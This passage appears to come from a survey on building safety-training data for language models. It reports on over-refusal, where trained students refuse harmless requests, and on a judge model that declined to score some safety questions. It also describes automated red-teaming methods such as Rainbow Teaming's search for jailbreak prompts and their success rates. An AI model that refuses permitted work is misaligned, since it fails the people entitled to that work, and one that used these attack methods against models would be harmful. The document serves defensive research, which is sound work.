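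$$R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the generator's prompt, $y$ is the target's answer and $R$ scores how harmful the answer is. The second term keeps the generator $\pi$ close to an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it doesn't produce gibberish. The third rewards randomness. The last two penalize a prompt for sharing phrases with earlier prompts and for resembling them in meaning.

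The models were tiny by current standards. GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, was both the generator and one of the targets. When the task was to continue film reviews, the curiosity-driven generator drew out about as many toxic answers as the ordinary one, but with much more varied prompts. On instruction-following tasks, it drew out more toxic answers and its prompts were more varied. An earlier method rewarded the generator for getting varied answers from the target, but this did not produce varied prompts.

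### Quality-diversity search

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, took a different route to variety, from evolutionary computing. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of every kind instead of the best one overall. Their archive was a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each cell. After filling it with rough first attempts, the search repeats these steps:

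1. It picks a prompt from the archive at random, say one about planning a crime, phrased as role play.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, say fraud with misspellings, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. A "mutator" model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new risk and once for the new style.
4. If the result shares too much wording with the original, the search discards it.
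5. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell.
6. If the new answer is less safe, the new prompt takes over the cell.

Moving between cells makes it possible to try a trick that worked for one harm on another. When Samvelyan and colleagues allowed changes only within a cell, the attacks succeeded less often. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in an archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B. Each round takes several model calls, so producing 100 prompts takes thousands of calls, far more per prompt than POLARIS needs for its untested requests.

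The prompts also depend on which model the search targets. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat succeeded 64% of the time on the less robust Mistral 7B, but prompts found against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. A developer should therefore search against the most robust student available, or the archive will fill with prompts that mostly fail on more robust models.

Several later systems changed the archive. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts in each cell and collected 10,418 unique prompts against a single target, while the original method keeps 100. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) stores labeled strategies instead of prompt texts, which makes the results easier to interpret but narrows the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups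 prompts by the similarity of their text.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts can differ in wording or embedding without posing different risks or using different styles of attack. They therefore use the grid in reinforcement learning, training several specialized generators instead of one and rewarding them for producing the kind of attack requested. They report about 28% better coverage of the grid than earlier trained generators. A fixed grid limits the search to risks that someone has listed as rows. That seems acceptable for a written policy, because its clauses supply the rows.

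Generators still produce less varied attacks over training when nothing in the reward prevents it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter generator three times, rewarding only success, while also training the defending model. First-attempt success against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. The variety of attacks on each request, measured by the distances between the attacks' embeddings, fell by 37–39%. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of pairs to 13–21%. Stories and hypotheticals made up 14% of the successful attacks early in training and 63% late in training.

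Part of the drop in variety occurred because the prompts got longer, and longer prompts tend to lie closer together. Among prompts of similar length, variety still fell by 28–32%. In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline. Tava ran no comparison with a novelty reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would prevent the loss.

### Students trained on generated prompts

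A method can produce impressive prompts that teach a student model very little. Four of these projects trained models on their prompts and tested them on inputs outside the training set, though some used inputs much further from the training data than others did.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general examples with all refusals removed, plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions on parts of the dataset. The table gives attack success rates in percent. HarmBench here consists of direct harmful requests, and "Do Anything Now" is a collection of human-written jailbreak templates.

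| Safety data added | HarmBench | Do Anything Now | WildJailbreak's own test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Older public safety datasets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 |
| All of WildJailbreak's types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |

Training on direct prompts taught the student to handle direct requests but did little against disguised ones. When it was trained only on disguised prompts, a fifth of the direct requests still got through. The last column overstates how well the method works, because those attacks came from the same pipeline as the training data. The first two columns are better evidence, although users' chat logs probably contain templates similar to "Do Anything Now".

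For TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues compared seven datasets by training Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each. Their main claim is that TRIDENT-Edge reduced attack success by 20% relative to the best older dataset. But it did clearly better on only three tests, one drawn from TRIDENT-Edge itself and two that they had rewritten with jailbreak methods also present in its training data. On HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a Chinese-language test, at least one older dataset did slightly better. Training on TRIDENT-Edge still greatly improved on the original model, for example from 35% to 8% on the Chinese test, but so did training on several of the other datasets.

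A second comparison is more convincing because it kept the underlying requests the same and varied only the disguises. On "Do Anything Now", the attack success rate was 49% for the untrained model, 26% and 30% for students trained on a single disguise, and 20% for the student trained on a mixture.

Samvelyan and colleagues' test comes closest to context distillation. They had Llama 2-chat 70B answer 1,200 Rainbow Teaming prompts under a handwritten safety instruction, then trained Llama 2-chat 7B on the answers. Attack success on 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they reran the whole search against the trained student, 39% of the new prompts worked. The held-out prompts came from searches against the model before this training, so they mostly tested whether the training had fixed weaknesses of the kind those searches had already found. Anyone who trains on prompts found by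 search should also report results from a fresh search against the trained model.

Sharma and colleagues built a more careful held-out test, with 5,681 attempts that use techniques and text changes missing from the training pipeline, some of them entirely new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts on its own, and the system with classifiers refused more than 95%, while refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Adding more kinds of text change to the training data generally improved detection. These results are limited evidence about distillation for two reasons. First, all the attempts pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test didn't cover new subjects. Second, a classifier only has to decide whether to block, whereas a student has to write the whole answer.

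### When to aim at a known gap

Broad generation spreads prompts over the whole policy, while targeted generation starts from a known gap. An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows the trade-off between them. They trained one model on requests from only two of their 14 categories and another on a sample from all 14. The first model did somewhat better on its two categories and worse on the rest.

A developer with a new policy who doesn't yet know where the student will fail should start with a broad prompt set. Targeted prompts become useful once there is a specific failure to fix, or when the policy makes a distinction that general-purpose tools don't. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, wanted a model that refuses to write political manipulation and propaganda but still answers factual questions about elections. Llama Guard's elections category covers only false information about how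 voting works, so a tree that starts from its categories would probably miss most of what this policy forbids.

Training Qwen3-8B on 40,293 generated harmful prompts about political manipulation raised its refusal rate on that subject from 9% to 85%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 2% to 74%. A targeted prompt set needs similar but permitted requests even more than a broad one does, because it trains the model so strongly toward refusal.

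For the address script, a targeted batch would keep the clause and the format fixed and vary everything else: the programming language, the source of the names, the user's claimed job, and whether the request is in English or Portuguese. About half of the prompts should be permitted requests, such as a shop owner asking for a script to clean up their own customers' delivery addresses. The developer should also set aside some variations before training, to test whether the student learned the clause or only the examples in the batch.

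### Defects in generated prompts

Near-duplicates are the easiest defect to measure. Without its similarity filter, Rainbow Teaming's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, because the search reused its best prompts across many cells. Overlap in wording within the archive nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. Filters based on shared phrases miss paraphrases, so it's worth also comparing embeddings and reading a sample from each cell.

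Refusals by the generator are harder to see. A model with ordinary safety training will decline to write many harmful requests, and a pipeline that silently skips these refusals ends up with the fewest prompts for the most severe harms. For this reason, Anthropic used a model without refusal training, and Wu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used "uncensored" versions of Llama. The final filter can also remove useful prompts. TRIDENT keeps only prompts that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, so it would probably discard many of the political prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues needed. Counting the prompts in each cell before and after every step will expose both problems.

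Some generated prompts are ones that nobody would send. One of WildJailbreak's harmless examples sets up a supposed code in which left-handed people are "southpaws" and asks why southpaws face "handedness bias". Attacks that an algorithm optimizes character by character are even stranger. Jiang and colleagues measured how improbable various attacks are as text, and those from one such method scored over 4,000, compared with about 9 for WildTeaming's. Generated harmful prompts also tend to state their intent. A 212-word TRIDENT prompt asks for help designing an algorithm and says three times that the purpose is to justify violent protests. A student trained on such prompts may come to rely on a stated harmful purpose, which the programmer with the column of names will not provide.

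That prompt comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), who used it in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* to illustrate how long prompts crowd out short ones. They selected training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. Long prompts activate more features simply because they contain more words. As a result, the obvious method of repeatedly adding whichever prompt activates the most safety features not yet covered fills the set with long jailbreaks.

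They chose 1,200 TRIDENT prompts in this way, trained on them, and compared the result with training on a random selection. The rate of unsafe answers on the S-Eval benchmark fell from 24.3% to 16.9% for jailbreaks but rose from 8.0% to 9.3% for plain harmful requests. When they divided each prompt's number of new features by its word count, the rate was 17.3% for jailbreaks and 6.4% for plain requests.

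## Prompts lost in filtering, and harmless prompts near the boundary

A prompt affects the student only if the pipeline keeps an answer to it for training. Most pipelines drop a prompt if the judge rejects every answer to it, so a prompt set can look complete on the developer's grid and still leave gaps in the training data. Suppose the privacy clause has 500 prompts, made up of 450 questions and 50 requests for code, and the filter keeps 440 of the questions and 20 of the code prompts. The filter has removed only 8% of the prompts overall, which few developers would worry about, but it has removed 60% of the code prompts, and the address script may well be among them.

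### Which prompts a filter removes

The number of prompts lost depends on the rule for keeping them. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a single answer to a prompt passes the judge, and assume attempts are independent. With one attempt, the prompt is kept with probability $\alpha$. If one acceptable answer out of $k$ is enough, it is kept with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. If all $k$ answers have to pass, the probability is $\alpha^k$.

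| Chance that one answer passes | One attempt | At least one of four | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 0.001% |

Keeping a prompt only if all five of the teacher's answers are judged safe gives some protection against a judge that misses an occasional unsafe answer, but it removes nearly every prompt the teacher finds difficult. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *SafeChain* to build training data for reasoning models. They drew 12,500 prompts of each of WildJailbreak's four types, had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answer each prompt five times, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. That left 40,000 of the 50,000 prompts. The set lost 31% of the direct harmful prompts and 26% of the disguised harmful ones, but only 12% of each harmless type. Both harmless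 types ended up with exactly 11,056 prompts, so the team may also have trimmed the set to reach a round total, and it is uncertain how much of the loss came from the filter.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested what a student learns from the prompts that this rule keeps. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B without any special instruction, applied the all-of-five filter and trained the same model on the result. Their safety score averages the unsafe-answer rates on three benchmarks with over-refusal on XSTest, so lower is better. It rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after. The model had mostly trained on prompts that it already handled well.

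Their own method first tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then removes this instruction before training. This is context distillation with a two-sentence policy. It lowered the score to 4.5%. The comparison changed both the instruction and the filter, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

Filters on harmless prompts lose difficult cases too. *WildJailbreak*'s harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks are supposed to teach a student not to refuse a prompt because of its appearance, so each one needs a training answer that isn't a refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a lenient rule that keeps such a prompt if at least one of four answers complies. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If those refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, all four answers would be refusals for about one prompt in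 a thousand, but the filter removed 9% of the prompts. The refusals must have been concentrated in a small group of prompts that the model refused almost every time, and those are the prompts it had the most to learn from.

### Recovering lost prompts

López-Ávila and colleagues, whose political prompts the previous section described, counted these losses and tried to repair them. They had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals by putting an instruction to refuse in its context. WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals and harmful content, then checked each answer. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool) had no accepted refusal.

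This is a far larger loss than Lee and colleagues had with the same model, when a single attempt at each general harmful prompt lost only 0.16%. Part of the difference probably comes from the model's earlier training, since Qwen3-8B refused under a tenth of the political prompts before any of this work. The filter may also contribute, because Lee and colleagues checked for unsafe answers with Llama Guard, whose categories barely cover political persuasion, so it would probably pass competent propaganda. A low loss can therefore mean either that the teacher follows the clause or that the judge isn't checking it.

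López-Ávila and colleagues compared three repairs:

- "Graft" gives each failed prompt a refusal that the model wrote for some other prompt. The borrowed refusal has to be neutral, with little wording in common with the prompt it came from.
- "Escalate" tries the same prompt again, up to four tiers in all. It first repeats the original instruction, then switches to a stronger one, then repeats that.
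- The combined method escalates first and grafts a refusal onto whatever still fails.

Escalation left 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. Grafting takes less compute and can supply a refusal for every prompt, but a refusal borrowed from another prompt can't mention anything specific to the request. A student trained on many of these may learn to refuse without learning which clause applies. Grafting also works only for refusals, because a helpful answer has to address the specific question asked.

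Keeping more prompts doesn't guarantee a better student. López-Ávila and colleagues show that a pipeline can lose a fifth of its prompts and recover nearly all of them, but not how much the recovered prompts improve behavior. They don't rank the repaired sets against each other or against the unrepaired one, and the files they trained on weren't aligned row by row.

*UnsafeChain* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2025) uses prompts that other pipelines discard. As López-Ávila and colleagues summarize it, the method keeps hard prompts that first drew unsafe answers and replaces those answers with corrected ones. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models whose internal signs of refusal persist through most of the reasoning, then drop sharply just before the answer. Training only on the examples with the largest drop improved safety about as much as other ways of filtering the data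 did. Both methods favor failures, which is the opposite of how the all-of-five rule selects prompts.

### What happens when the set contains only refusals

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the escalated set, with no harmless prompts. The model's refusal of political manipulation rose from 9% to 85%, and its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. On HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which test general harms, its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14% after four passes through the data.

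The drop in unsafe answers may reflect transfer from propaganda to weapons and fraud, or a general tendency to refuse. A model that refuses three quarters of the harmless questions that sound dangerous will refuse dangerous ones too, and López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects can't be separated here. The student that Lee and colleagues trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to 9.14%, 0.32% and 7.35% of the prompts on the same three benchmarks, while refusing only 1.2% on XSTest. It was less safe by the first measure but far more useful.

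Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models refuse harmless prompts because harmful prompts consist mostly of harmless material, and training attaches refusal to that material too. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "can you help me" and mentions a video and a product, all of which become linked to refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep the rest, so that breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 model on the harmful prompts alone. The model refused 4% of the harmless rewrites before training and all of them afterwards. After training, it also refused 96% of looser rewrites, which dropped several details of the original request.

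Adding a lot of harmless data didn't solve the problem when that data was about other things. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 of their own harmless rewrites. The table shows percentage rates for the Llama 3 model. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Harmless training data | OR-Bench refused | Ordinary chat refused | GSM8K refused | Attack success on SORRY-Bench |
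|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 99.9 | 57.2 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
| 248 harmless rewrites | 59.2 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The student still refused nearly every school mathematics problem, even with 22,000 harmless examples in its training data. The 248 rewrites removed almost all of those refusals, but attack success rose from 1.4% to 8.0% and over-refusal stayed well above its original level. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, so the exact rates are rough, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. When they used looser rewrites as the harmless data, refusal of ordinary chat rose back to 55–60%.

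*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to the same similarity by comparing gradients, the directions in which training pushes the model's weights. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them produce similar gradients, so training the model to refuse the harmful ones also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The paper adds a training stage before safety training to teach the model to tell the two apart.

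Half the cells in the earlier section's grid were permitted requests. To prevent over-refusal, those cells need prompts as close as possible to the forbidden ones, rather than requests for recipes or holiday plans.

### Boundary pairs

A boundary pair is the most direct way to mark where a policy clause stops applying. López-Ávila and colleagues had a model write such pairs, each with a request for facts and a request for persuasion or propaganda on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is an instruction to argue that its enforcement was malicious. A student model can't separate the two by topic.

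The test used 1,539 pairs of harmless and harmful prompts, built from an earlier collection of political prompts and kept out of training. After about 5,000 harmless prompts from other pairs were added to the training data, the student's refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless test prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones. It answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones. Many developers would make that trade for one-sided political essays, but probably not for a policy clause about nerve agents, where they would need to add harmful prompts as well or accept more over-refusal.

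The effect also appeared in a second model. After twelve passes through a different training mixture, the harmless halves of the pairs cut over-refusal on the test pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. Refusal on the harmful side fell by 3 and 4 percentage points, respectively. Over-refusal hardly changed in either model on XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. The pairs taught the student where the political boundary lies, but these other questions need their own training prompts.

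Generated pairs also need human review. One of the harmless prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues print is a question about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. A filter that checks only for refusals would pass an answer that treats the coup as real. Whether the harmful prompt in a pair deserves that label also depends on the policy. Under the interpretation in the audit described earlier, OpenAI's Model Spec permits an essay against vaccines, and a policy like that would presumably permit an essay against a border agency too.

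### Harmless prompts need suitable answers

Boundary pairs cover prompts near one clause, so a training set also needs other kinds of harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues tried 5,000 examples from *SafeChain*, first with the original answers from the larger DeepSeek model, then with answers written by the student, Qwen3-8B, that WildGuard classified as non-refusals. With the student's own answers, XSTest over-refusal fell from 15.20% to 5.20% in the set with one attempt per harmful prompt, and from 25.20% to 4.40% in the grafted set. Unsafe answers rose modestly.

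The two versions shared nearly all their prompts, but the new answers came from a different source and had also passed a check. A similar check made no significant difference on the boundary data, where Qwen3-8B wrote both sets of answers. This suggests that the source of the answers mattered more than the check, though the experiment is not conclusive.

They also generated 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming wording, in 18 types that include double meanings, figures of speech, fictional characters and public information about public bodies. Adding these to the refusal data reduced over-refusal on XSTest but produced more unsafe answers than refusal-only training did later in the run. Different kinds of harmless data therefore fix different mistakes, and their effects aren't simply additive.

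These results are all limited to political persuasion, and most runs used one model and one random seed. In a check with a second seed, over-refusal differed by up to 8 percentage points on XSTest and up to 6.5 on the test pairs. The boundary effect is much larger than these differences, but the drop from 15.20% to 5.20% is only slightly larger, although the second drop in the grafted set makes chance a less likely explanation. WildGuard both filtered the training answers and measured refusals in the tests, so anything it consistently misses would affect both.

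### How much general data to include

Harmless data from outside the policy is still useful because it keeps the student from treating refusal as its main task. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, learned this by accident while training a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They expanded the harmful part of their data to 1,539 refusals but left the general part at 200 examples, or about 11% of the mixture, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests. Raising the general part to 1,700 examples reduced over-refusal to 23.5%. Many of the remaining mistakes involved people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Adding 135 helpful examples, including extra copies of good answers to such requests, halved the rate to 11.8%.

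They then trained six models, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and varying the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the mixture.

The models refused every harmful test request at shares up to 30%. They refused 93.8% at a share of 40%, 87.5% at 50% and 93.8% at 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a share of 10% to 8.8% at 40% and 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Menezes and colleagues recommend a share of about 40%.

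The tests had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, and each mixture had one training run. The rise in over-refusal at the end of the scan is only from two refused requests to four. The fall from eleven refused requests to two or three is more convincing, and it agrees with the accident that prompted the scan. The models with more general data also trained for longer, because the number of other examples was fixed. A set that is 10% general data has about 2,000 examples, while one that is 60% general data has about 4,500. The 40% figure is a reasonable starting point for a similar small model, but a developer with another model or policy should repeat the scan with a few hundred test requests of each kind.

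### Logging what the filter removes

Most of these losses went unnoticed until someone checked for them. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't save the prompts dropped from their first single-attempt set, and their logs for the escalated set don't record how many prompts each retry recovered. Menezes and colleagues used Claude as the judge in their evaluation and found that it declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The service returned these refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so the average covered only four questions in all eight earlier reports that the team checked. In a training pipeline, the same behavior would remove the prompts on the most sensitive subjects without raising an error.

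A log that catches these problems is simple to keep:

1. Before generating any answers, give every prompt a permanent identifier and record its clause, its side of the boundary, and its format, language and conversation type. A prompt that tests two clauses gets both labels.
2. Save every attempt, including rejected ones, with the policy text and any extra instruction that the teacher read.
3. Record why each attempt failed. The useful categories are that the teacher complied when it should have refused, refused when it should have complied, gave an otherwise unacceptable answer, or ran out of length, and that the judge gave no usable verdict.
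4. After filtering, calculate the share of prompts that survived for each clause, separately for forbidden and permitted requests. Then do the same for each format and language within the clause, and recalculate the coverage scores on the survivors alone.
5. Read a sample of the losses from each clause, starting with the clauses that lost the largest share. If the prompt has the wrong label, relabel it. If the judge misread the clause, change the judge's instructions and run it again on the saved answers. If two readers disagree about the right answer, the policy needs an edit.
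6. Retry the prompts that the teacher got wrong, and have a person or a stronger model rewrite the answers that still fail. Mark each surviving answer as a first attempt, a retry, a borrowed refusal or a rewrite, so that a later failure in the student can be traced to its source.

López-Ávila and colleagues' record of their alarming but harmless prompts shows the value of step 4. The filters removed 220 of the 12,175 prompts (1.8%). They removed about 1% of the prompts that use a sensitive word in a professional setting, but about 6% of those about demographic statistics or in the style of satire. The last two types each started with fewer than 100 prompts, compared with more than 3,000 for words with double meanings, so their losses barely affected the overall rate.

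## How many safety examples are needed, and how varied

The grid in the earlier section had 1,440 cells, so a set of about 3,000 prompts would put two in each. Published experiments suggest this is roughly the right order of magnitude. Most of the measured gain in safety comes from the first few hundred to few thousand examples, and sets ten or a hundred times larger usually add much less. These experiments mostly taught models to refuse familiar harms such as fraud, weapons and hate speech, so a policy with unusual rules may need more examples. Researchers agree much less about how varied the examples have to be.

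### A few hundred examples, then over-refusal

Many early open chat models had no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of them refusals. They made six mixtures by adding between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the same 20,000 general instructions, and trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on each. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the models substantially safer without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

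Bianchi and colleagues tried no more than 2,000 examples, although Li and colleagues cite their work for the claim that over-refusal increases beyond that number. The Bianchi data also had no harmless prompts resembling the harmful ones, so nearly every added example pushed the model toward refusal. The lack of such prompts, rather than the number of examples, may have caused the over-refusal.

### STAR-1 and the quality of the answers

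Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, looked for the best thousand safety examples for training reasoning models. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each one with the policy for its category in context. GPT-4o then scored every answer from 0 to 10 on its safety, its use of only the relevant rules, and its reasoning. Only 2,368 answers scored 10 on all three. The team then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

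They compared this set with SafeChain, the 40,000 examples from the previous section that passed the all-of-five filter. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that two Qwen-based models answered safely, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1 | 67.1 |
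| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 with medium scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only 4 to 5 percentage points, while replacing medium-scoring answers with top-scoring ones added 9 to 14. The gap between the two datasets is harder to interpret because SafeChain's answers don't cite a policy and more than half of its prompts are harmless. A random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples has about 450 harmful requests, compared with 1,000 in STAR-1.

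Training on STAR-1's set of only harmful requests also caused over-refusal. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the requests and kept 915 after filtering. Adding these to the training data reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 31.1% to 21.9%, averaged over two models, but the share of safe answers also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The scoring filter removed 94% of the unique requests, and the final step balanced only source and category, so a developer who copies this method should also check how many requests of each format were lost.

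### Egida: more examples or more kinds of examples

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested both the number and variety of examples. They gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and labeled each by hand with one or more of 27 topics. They then rewrote the requests in 20 attack styles, such as putting the request in the past tense or hiding it in Python code. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts, including the original requests.

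The researchers grouped the topics into nine areas and trained on six of them and eleven attack styles. For testing, they held out the other three areas (health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances) and nine other attack styles, including the ones that worked best against the original models.

The team trained four Llama and Qwen models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers to a prompt. For each model, they kept only the training prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from it, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from an unrelated model. This left between 2,153 and 6,410 examples per model. A model would probably learn less from a random set of the same size, because it would already answer many of those prompts safely.

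Attack success on the unseen areas and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and three of the four models made most of their gains within about 2,000 examples. The fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept improving roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B after training on 1,000 examples. Training on the largest of these sets would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one, so trying several set sizes is affordable.

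To test variety, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on examples from one, two, four or six areas and in one to twelve styles, apparently counting the plain request as a style. More variety sometimes reduced attack success, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety "helps with robustness but is not fundamental."

The effect of additional safety examples on over-refusal varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B began refusing many more harmless prompts after about 2,000 examples, and its refusal rate passed 20% at close to 4,000. The other three models' rates stayed fairly stable on the original data. The team then added prompts from other datasets to build sets of up to 100,000 examples for two of the models. At 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 70% of those in its hard subset, while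 Qwen-2.5-72B barely changed even at 100,000. A dataset size that causes little over-refusal in one model can therefore make another nearly unusable on sensitive subjects.

The team counted refusals by keyword and used Llama Guard to judge safety. In a check on 1,000 requests, five of the researchers agreed with Llama Guard 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Llama Guard's judgments are reliable enough to detect a drop of 20 points, but they could easily miss a difference of a few points between two levels of variety.

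### "Less is Safer": selecting prompts by their features

Li and colleagues used the feature-based selection described earlier to build Less is Safer, a full dataset of only 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, and half are harmless prompts that look dangerous.

The method first has to find out which features concern safety. Let $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ be the share of prompts in a safety dataset that activate feature $j$, and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ the share in a general dataset. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the feature's score is

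$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}.$$

Every feature with a score above zero counts as safety-related. The logarithms keep rare features from scoring low because they are rare. A feature active in 20% of safety prompts and 2% of general ones scores 2.5. A feature active in 1% of safety prompts and 0.05% of general ones scores 3.0, although its two percentages are much closer together. Features for biological weapons and pornography score high, and features for punctuation score low.

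The algorithm then applies the per-word rule from the earlier section. It adds the prompt that contributes the most new safety features per word, and breaks ties by the total score of those new features.

For the harmless half, the algorithm selects 1,200 seeds from OR-Bench, and a generator rewrites each one to look riskier. If a safety classifier doesn't flag the new version, the generator makes it more alarming. If the classifier does flag it, a judge checks whether the prompt has become harmful, and if it has, the generator revises it again. Once a prompt looks harmful but isn't, a fourth model answers its harmless part and avoids the risky part. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of 200 sampled prompts.

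Li and colleagues took two models that had no prior safety training and trained them on this dataset and on several larger ones. The table gives percentages averaged over their six safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
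| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |

Both TRIDENT datasets led to fewer unsafe answers than the small dataset from Less is Safer, but also to much more over-refusal. The small dataset does better on Li and colleagues' combined score, which gives the two problems about equal weight. A developer whose policy covers biological weapons would probably weigh them differently.

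Most of the advantage seems to come from including harmless prompts. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 2,400 harmful prompts selected by their method, with no harmless ones, 2.1% of its answers were unsafe and it refused 56.5% of harmless requests. When they trained it on the random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge, the rates were 2.3% and 52.0%, so at this size feature-based selection was no better overall than a random draw.

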